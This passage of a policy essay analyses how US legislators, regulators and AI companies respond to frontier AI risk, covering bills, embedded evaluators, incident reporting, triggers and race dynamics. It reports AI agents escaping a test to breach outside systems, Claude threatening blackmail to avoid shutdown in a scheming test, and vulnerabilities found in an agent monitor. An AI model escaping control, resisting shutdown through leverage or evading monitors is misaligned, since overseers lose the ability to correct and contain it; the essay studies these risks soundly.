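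The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

Yet this bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the developer offers to others. The breach began during one of OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act seems to fit the case better. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would have to report any "loss of control", and the bill's exception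 for designed evaluations appears to apply only to deception by a model.

The FRONTIER Act was ready, but that wasn't enough to get it passed. The House Science Committee approved its share of the wider package in July, but by mid-September none of those bills had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was in another committee, where he hoped for a hearing in November. The House then left Washington until after the elections.

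By November the politics had changed. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan rewrote it to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes. A proposal can need rewriting when the politics change, even if the problem it addresses has become more urgent.

Companies prepare proposals too. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Department of Commerce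 would need a judge's order to block the model, and other agencies would lose any power to suspend it.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, warned that passing a weak AI bill could close the policy window and prevent stronger rules later. Kingdon's theory gives this fear some support. But a weak law can also be a first step, as the Montreal Protocol was, if it includes regular reviews and is easy to tighten. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise its draft after safety campaigners objected.

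### What the bills would require, and when

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further.

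| Proposal | Main requirements | When they would apply |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, but no binding federal safety standards | The July version sets 180-day deadlines for the main rules |
| MONITOR Act | A licence for each advanced model, with independent organisations checking it | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing inside the companies, binding safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
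| Sanders-Casar bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and government approval before any advanced system's public release | Development pauses until a new department has written rules |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would place more duties on larger developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would have to publish reports on it and disclose incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety plan and a yearly audit. A licensed outside organisation would continually check the roughly five companies above $5 billion and $10 billion on those two measures.

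The SAFE AI Act is the first of these bills to address the speed of AI development directly. Under it, a federal testing centre could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research, which OpenAI has set as a goal for March 2028.

They see the bill's 18-month delay as its biggest problem. If time horizons double every four months, 18 months is 4.5 doublings, so by the time the main rules took effect, AI could do tasks about 23 times as long as when Congress passed them. At METR's slowest estimate, a doubling every 196 days, the tasks would be about seven times as long. Even if the new Congress passed the bill on its first day in January 2027, most provisions would take effect in July 2028, after OpenAI's target date.

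Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because the regulator has to hire testers and write standards. The EU's AI Act had a similar two-year wait. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power makes the wait less dangerous, but to use it well, the Secretary would need to know which models were dangerous before most of the testing system existed.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, late rules would prolong the pause, so developers would have a strong reason to want them finished. They would lose little from a delay under the SAFE AI Act, because they could carry on much as before while officials wrote the rules. The pressure of a pause could speed up the rules, but it could also lead the companies to press for weak ones. A pause would also stop useful research along with dangerous research, and Casar acknowledges objections to pausing without an international agreement.

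The definition of superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill may matter as much as the ban. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the definition's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secure systems without permission. Current models do some of this. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people. Depending on how officials applied these tests, the bill could affect products already on sale.

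In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei suggested a narrower delay, under which companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. At a four-month doubling time, that is half to three-quarters of a doubling, but a company could fall much further behind if its rivals didn't have to wait.

### How far the response got

American politicians noticed the breach within days, but they disagreed about what it meant. When they announced the SAFE AI Act, its sponsors pointed to AI systems that had escaped from tests and hacked other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Trump responded with an accord that left the companies in charge of their own safety. It took 70 days to reach voluntary commitments and 135 to set dates for carrying them out.

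Congress had passed no frontier AI law by 4 December, 136 days after the disclosure. This isn't unusually slow compared with earlier crises. A law that took as long as the Oil Pollution Act would pass in December 2027, and if it had the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, its main duties would begin in June 2029. The law after the September 2001 attacks came much faster, but those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and nothing comparable happened in 2026.

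The evidence so far contradicts Leicht's expectation that near-misses would attract little attention. Members of Congress introduced several bills after incidents that, by Baker Botts' account, hadn't caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. People also connected the breach with AI immediately, because OpenAI identified its own agents. A criminal group that used an AI model for an attack would have no reason to tell investigators.

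A newer example is harder to judge. In early December, after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the National Security Agency urged immediate improvements to encryption standards, but the White House maintained that the companies' discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. Officials were at least discussing a danger before an attack had made it obvious.

### Would Congress have moved anyway?

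Obernolte and Trahan published their draft seven weeks before the breach, so the breach can't explain why Congress started work on frontier AI. According to LawAI, Trahan supported the draft because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models. Trump had signed an order on voluntary reviews of frontier models shortly before the draft appeared. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports a survey from early 2026 in which 65 per cent of Americans already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

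Data centres may explain much of the voters' interest in AI. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice of candidate, but the poll combined the two, so it can't distinguish fear of powerful AI from anger about electricity bills. Wiblin, who wants strong AI laws, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing to the Democrats (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

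Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits and energy that would protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres. The SAFE AI Act had no public outline at that point. This fits Leicht's warning that public attention may settle on a different part of the AI problem, although a senator can support both bills.

The Democrats' stronger position after the election explains one change in the bills at least as well as the breach does. Some Democrats had opposed the June draft because it overrode stronger state laws. The party then won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen days later, both the SAFE AI outline and Trahan's revised plan preserved stronger state laws, as the coalition had asked in its September letter.

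The Nvidia scandal began too late to explain the early bills or the accord. On 29 October the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was close to a former executive at one of Nvidia's customers whom American intelligence officials considered a Chinese intelligence asset. The scandal led to hearings and strengthened support for tighter controls on chip exports. Senator Elizabeth Warren also used it to argue that technology companies can't police themselves, so it may help AI bills indirectly.

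The chip case shows how much existing legal powers can matter. On 16 November, 18 days after the first report, the Commerce Department issued a rule that addressed a loophole in its chip controls. Officials may have started drafting it earlier, but they didn't need Congress to pass a law. Frontier models had no comparable federal regulator when OpenAI disclosed the breach.

The subjects of the later bills are the best evidence that the breach mattered. Data-centre costs and chip smuggling don't explain why members of Congress wanted to track rogue AI agents or watch for AI that improves itself. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an announcement from Rep. George Whitesides' office of a bill on self-improving systems, cited the previous month's escape from a test. This isn't proof that the breach led to the bill, because politicians often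 use whatever is in the news to promote a bill they already want. The breach probably increased the number of proposals and the attention they received, while the election changed which of them had a chance.

### The next Congress

Any AI bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it could take subjects away from their own committees. If they succeed, several committees will again handle parts of the same problem, as they did with Obernolte and Trahan's package.

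If every Senate Democrat supported a bill regulating frontier AI, it would need four Republican votes to reach the usual threshold of 60. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks four in five Americans favour safety rules even if they slow AI down, but he expects an override to be difficult unless Congress weakens the bill. He thinks smaller measures that both parties like have a better chance, possibly including mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Congress could also attach AI rules to a larger bill that Trump needs to sign.

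## What would make organisations act earlier?

Earlier warnings don't help much if an organisation is slow at a later stage. Of the 1,929 days between the proposal of the EU's AI Act and its enforcement on general-purpose models, 731 were a waiting period that legislators chose, and better monitoring would not have shortened it. An organisation therefore has to find out whether it is slow to notice a warning, believe it, decide what to do or carry out the decision before it picks a remedy.

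### Noticing: government staff who test models

A government that employs its own AI testers doesn't have to rely on what companies report about themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-known example, and it has shown that such a body can correct false warnings as well as raise true ones. In July 2025 it criticised tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the institute's complaint that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one well-known test, Anthropic's Claude threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to stop him from shutting it down. Most press coverage didn't explain that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail, so a minister who had read only the headlines would have misjudged the danger.

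The main weakness of AI safety testing is the science behind it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are a poor guide to how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that tests are less accurate for several agents working together than for a single model. Government testers also need access to the models, and Britain's testers get it only if the companies and the American government consent.

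### Noticing: incident reports

An incident-reporting rule requires a company to tell an authority within a fixed time when its AI does something dangerous. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to notify Australia after discovering that its systems had entered the Medicare portal. A 72-hour rule would have cut that delay by between 7 and 37 days. It would not have shortened the one to three months before OpenAI noticed, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't detected.

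AI incident reporting could be modelled on aviation's. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and controllers, who get limited protection from penalties if they report their own unintentional mistakes. AI companies have more to lose from a report than a pilot does, so protection alone may not be enough. They will also argue about what counts as an incident.

Until such systems exist, officials have to rely partly on the news. Xavier (2026) writes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that press reports may give early warning but are a poor measure of harm, because journalists cover some kinds of incident much more than others.

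### Noticing: evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but reports to an outside organisation. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have since made quite different arrangements. The table draws on Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

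| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| **Evaluators** | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **Access** | About the same as the company's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Models, data and staff chosen for each assessment, without the company's internal messages |
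| **Subject** | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Four agreed topics, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| **Publication** | No company veto, and redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Varies. OpenAI can redact Apollo's confidential material, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

Zvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo, and none includes a check on whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI said the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this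 and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information.

Some evidence suggests that outside evaluators will contradict a company that gives them access. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR found that the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about risk. METR also reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Outside evaluation can also cover several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the evaluators access to their most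 capable internal models.

Outside review is not especially fast, though. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report on 20 October and 5 November, 7 to 14 weeks after the report. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would grow by 30 to 75 per cent in that time. Evaluators already inside the company should be quicker.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Bank examiners also act with a regulator's legal powers, while an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement.

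Evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest with the companies they assess. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company with which they do other significant business. Paying evaluators from a public fund, financed by a levy on developers, would reduce this conflict but would probably need a law.

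### Believing: forecasts tied to decisions

Officials can argue about AGI forecasts for years without changing anything. A forecast is more useful if the agency decides beforehand which probability would make it act. If preparing costs *c* and would prevent a loss of *H*, and the agency can't usefully wait, it should prepare when the probability of the danger exceeds

*c* / *H*

Suppose an agency could spend £10 million on preparation that would prevent a £200 million loss. It should do so if the probability of the loss is above 5 per cent. Two forecasters who put that probability at 8 and 60 per cent disagree profoundly about AGI, but both estimates justify preparing, so officials don't need to settle which is right before they act.

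A planning unit could commission the forecasts, and the official who controls the budget would have to sign off on the threshold. The best historical support is the MAUD report, which prompted the American government to act by giving a cost and a date for an uncertain weapon. One wartime case doesn't show that ordinary agencies would respond the same way. The main weakness is that *H* is usually a guess, so an official who dislikes the answer can change *H*.

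### Believing: rehearsing a crisis

People may take a danger more seriously after dealing with it, even in a game. *Infinite Potential* summarises 26 games about AGI's economic and social effects that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. A game usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included people who had served in government or led businesses and civil-society groups, as well as think-tank staff and AI policy specialists.

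They kept returning to the same problems:

- In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining, unemployment insurance or job programmes could respond.
- Income tax revenue would fall just as people needed more public spending.
- A few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight.
- The United States could destabilise itself by adopting AI quickly to keep up with China, or lose ground by slowing down. Players found no easy way out.

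*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report in the series, explains the method. It describes four runs of a game set 12 to 18 months ahead, in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack through robots, vehicles and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack.

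If the players blamed China for the attack, they wanted to prepare for war, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to contain it. They could hardly do both, so they asked for a way to trace AI attacks quickly. Rich Girven of RAND writes that the purpose of the games is "not prediction but preparedness", and this request is the sort of result they are meant to produce, because an agency can start building such a system now.

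A game shows what its players think, but not what their institutions would do, because the players don't have to win a vote, find the money or risk their careers. Nor do they have to judge whether the crisis is real, since a facilitator tells them it is. When players in 26 games say that AGI would overwhelm the safety net, their answers aren't 26 independent pieces of evidence, because the same organisation wrote the crises and chose the players. In the four cyberattack games, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts.

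Real exercises have a mixed record. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. Many of the recommendations were still outstanding when COVID-19 arrived. The exercise had helped to convince officials of the problem, but more of the delay came in acting on it. A government that runs its own exercises can at least assign the follow-up work. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports that Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI in 2025. A year after such an exercise, an auditor could check how many of the gaps it revealed had been closed.

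### Deciding: a worked trigger

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that sets off a specified action. It lets people debate the response before they are under pressure. It also protects the official who acts, because raising a false alarm is less embarrassing when the rules required it.

The threshold has to allow for the agency's own slowness. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous to a country's infrastructure at a time horizon of *h*<sub>d</sub>, that horizons double every *D* months and that the agency needs *L* months to respond. It must start when the horizon reaches

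*h*<sub>d</sub> × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

This example assumes that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that would take a person 320 hours, or eight working weeks, and that the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months. The 320-hour figure is invented.

| Time the agency needs to respond | Horizon at which it must start |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 113 hours |
| 12 months | 40 hours |
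| 24 months | 5 hours |

If hacking horizons are similar to METR's general ones, the slowest agency should have started by February 2026, when METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. The second-hand estimate for recent models, about one working week, means that the 12-month agency should be starting now. Only the fastest agency still has time to write a trigger, which might look like this:

| Part | Example |
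|---|---|
| **Indicator** | The longest hacking task, in skilled-human time, that any available model completes half the time in the government's own secret tests |
| **Threshold** | 113 hours |
| **Action** | Hospitals and suppliers of water and electricity must repair critical software flaws within three days |
| **Owner** | The head of the cybersecurity agency |
| **Deadline** | An order within seven days of the result, and full compliance within six months |
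| **If the owner doesn't act** | The owner must publish the reasons and a date for the next test |

The agency also has to decide what to do when the measurement is uncertain. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.6 was more than five times its central estimate. If future estimates are as uncertain, a trigger that uses the upper end will go off about ten months earlier than one that uses the central estimate. It will also cause more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers. Lawyers and officials will argue over that choice after the test unless the agency writes it down beforehand.

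### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

AI companies have already set triggers for their own actions. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models that crossed certain capability levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the policy set out the measures needed to keep risk acceptable at each level and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

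The company gave three main reasons, set out by Anthropic (2026):

1. **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.
2. **Governments had not joined in.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
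3. **One company couldn't meet the highest requirements.** Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting models from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

Competition was also a factor. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

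Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding, and it promises a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that some of them no longer give any weight to AI companies' safety commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to change as models improved. That is a reasonable defence of revising the safeguards, but a weaker defence of removing the commitment to pause, which was there in case the safeguards proved too hard.

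The policy had effects while it lasted. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. It says the requirement led it to build better filters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the policy's first version.

So a voluntary trigger can work when the required action doesn't set the company back much. Anthropic describes the cost of those safeguards as reasonable, whereas a pause could have lost it its position in the industry. It withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels with the hardest requirements. Companies still pause voluntarily, as Anthropic's six-week delay later that year shows, but they choose when to start and stop. Under competition, a trigger that would set a company back badly probably needs an outside enforcer,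 and it has to bind the company's rivals too. A regulator would still face the problem of ambiguous tests.

### Carrying out: powers and rules prepared in advance

The evidence is clearest for pre-authorised powers, since South Korea took 60 days to expand testing for Zika and 10 days for COVID-19 under the same rules. For AGI, RAND recommends emergency fiscal tools that a government could use as soon as job losses pass a set level. A legislature would have to authorise these tools, and a finance or labour ministry would run them.

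The United States already has something similar. Under a 1970 law, unemployed people can get up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when unemployment in their state passes certain thresholds. One test compares current unemployment with earlier years, so the extra benefits can stop because unemployment has stayed high for a long time. Congress had to let states change the comparison in 2010 for this reason. A measure based on claims could also miss unemployment caused by AI if companies stop hiring young people, because many people who have never had a job can't claim unemployment insurance.

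The main weakness of pre-authorised powers is that legislators have to imagine the emergency in advance. South Korea's testing law, for example, didn't help with vaccines.

Scheduled reviews are a partial answer. Xavier proposes that public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months and combine this with automatic triggers for stricter controls. He intends the system to work whether AI progress slows down, continues or accelerates, but he hasn't tested it. How often reviews are needed depends on how fast the technology changes. The Montreal Protocol's four-year limit between reviews was short enough for CFCs, but if AI time horizons double every four months, they would double 12 times in that period. Parliaments can't rewrite a law every quarter, so they would have to keep control of the main principles and let a regulator change the details.

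### Closing the government's adoption gap

An agency that uses AI well might be quicker at all four stages. Vaintrob (2025), of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, makes this case for the American federal government in *The AI Adoption Gap*. When she wrote, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense had 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. These figures are now old, but many of the causes of low adoption she lists, such as outdated computer systems, scarce technical staff and officials who gain little by taking a risk, change slowly.

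She gives three reasons to close the gap. Officials will need AI to deal with fast-moving problems that AI causes. Elected bodies will lose influence if companies and lobbyists have much better tools than they do. And a government that waits may adopt AI in a panic after a crisis, without time to test it.

The third reason is the most original, because it makes caution a reason to start early. An agency that begins with low-risk uses can learn what goes wrong while mistakes do little harm. Vaintrob also warns that the gap will widen. If an agency is always a year behind and the leading time horizon doubles every four months, its models will always have an eighth of that horizon, so the difference in hours will keep growing.

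Several of her remedies are administrative. Once one agency has approved an AI product, others could rely on that approval. Standard contract terms would save each agency from negotiating its own, and better pay and faster security clearances would help with hiring. Outside experts could form standby teams to join an agency temporarily in an emergency. Personnel and procurement offices could do much of this without a new AI law.

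Hasty adoption creates its own dangers. A poorly tested system could leak sensitive data or fail in an important service. An agency could come to depend on a supplier it is supposed to regulate. Whoever controls the supplier's model might also influence the agency's decisions in ways that are hard to detect. Vaintrob suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it. She also wants backup systems, with qualified staff ready to take over if the AI fails.

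Her case rests mostly on argument, not on a comparison of agencies that adopted AI early and late. One example suggests that adoption alone won't be enough. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field study of a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms faster. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it identified didn't exist, but the department was slow and inconsistent in following up because it had no clear process for acting on the results.

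### What speed can cost

Faster decisions can be worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND game in which China tries to build AGI within a year and an American company then claims to have built it. Some players thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage, and they favoured an aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its normal procedures. If they were wrong about the advantage, the government would have given up the checks those procedures provide for nothing.

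Bullock and colleagues describe two opposite dangers. A government that uses AGI to watch and control people could become despotic, while one that falls too far behind companies and other groups could lose the ability to govern. Measures that help governments act faster reduce the second danger but may increase the first.

Expiry dates and court review are the usual safeguards for emergency powers, but neither is fully reliable. In 2001 Congress gave many of the Patriot Act's new surveillance powers an expiry date, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Expiry dates can also interrupt useful protections. In October 2025 an American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks because Congress hadn't renewed it. An expiry date is therefore better suited to a power that restricts people than to a routine protection that everyone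 relies on.

A law could let a regulator block a dangerous model at once and require a judge to confirm the order within, say, 14 days. The regulator could then act without waiting for a court, which can be slow, but couldn't extend an emergency on its own authority. The judge would still need technical advice from someone who doesn't work for either side.

Some procedures take longer than they need to. In 2020 the FDA's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a legal duty to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead may have contributed to the delay. The notice gives outsiders a chance to prepare, but an agency could still give it and lose less time by announcing a provisional date before the results arrive.

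### Slowing AI down instead

The opposite approach is to slow the technology so that institutions have more time. In the trigger formula above, only the ratio *L*/*D* matters. If an agency needs 24 months to respond and horizons double every four months, they will double six times before the agency is ready. The agency can cut this to three doublings by responding twice as fast, or AI developers can by improving their models half as fast.

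But a developer that slows down alone may simply fall behind. The chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, as Semafor reports. A small example shows why. Suppose that a company gains 3 by racing while its only rival slows down, and loses 3 if the rival races while it slows down. Each company that races also adds 2 to a risk that both of them bear. The table gives the first company's result:

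| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 0 | −5 |
| **Company races** | 1 | −4 |

The company is better off by 1 if it races, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and each gets −4, although both would prefer to slow down together.

If the danger is larger, so that each company that races adds 4 to the shared risk instead of 2, slowing down becomes the better choice in both columns. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses more elaborate models and reaches a related conclusion, that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. In the original example, a penalty of more than 1 for racing would also make slowing down the better choice, but somebody has to detect the racing and impose the penalty, and no authority can do this to companies in both the United States and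 China.

The companies and countries also have to agree on how large the danger is. In RAND's game about the Chinese project, players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold China back, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an agreement with China.

Even a successful slowdown only helps institutions that use the extra time. Two years after Labour's election promise, Britain still had no bill on frontier models. A slowdown would also delay whatever good AI can do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on measures that reduce the risk of disaster whichever course AGI takes, instead of racing to develop AGI or restricting it. One such measure is making US AI systems more resilient.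 A country can take these measures alone, which avoids the coordination problem, but they don't give anyone more time.

### Ranking the measures

In the table, 1 is the best rank. The first ranking orders the measures by how well the evidence shows that they make institutions act earlier, and the second by how useful they would be if AGI turned out to be decades away. Both rankings are judgements, and neighbouring measures could reasonably swap places.

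| Measure | Evidence | Value if AGI is distant | Main reason for the ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-authorised powers | 1 | 5 | Cut a real response from 60 days to 10, but only for emergencies that legislators foresee |
| Scheduled reviews | 2 | 4 | Tightened the ozone treaty repeatedly, and can loosen rules too |
| Government evaluation staff | 3 | 3 | Have exposed weak tests, and can check the AI that governments buy |
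| Embedded evaluators | 4 | 9 | Have contradicted a company's claims, but mostly study risks from the most advanced models |
| Forecasts tied to decisions | 5 | 8 | One strong wartime case |
| Incident reports | 6 | 2 | Long used in aviation, barely tried in AI, and useful for today's systems |
| Triggers | 7 | 6 | Worked for affordable safeguards, and cost little if they never go off |
| Faster hiring and procurement | 8 | 1 | Little direct evidence of earlier action on AI, but would improve almost everything an agency does |
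| Crisis exercises | 9 | 7 | Find gaps that officials may not fix |
| Slowing development | 10 | 10 | Untested on this scale, and costly if the danger is far off |

The two rankings differ most for hiring and procurement. Nobody has shown that improving either would make a government respond sooner to AGI, but the benefits to ordinary services would justify the cost. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls such spending a "no regret" investment. A sceptic who expects AGI in 2060 could still support the first four measures in the second ranking.

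Slowing development is last in both columns, but its value depends more than any other measure's on when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives within two years, an agency that needs three years to respond may not be able to hire, legislate or rehearse in time, and a slowdown would help it more than any of the other nine measures.
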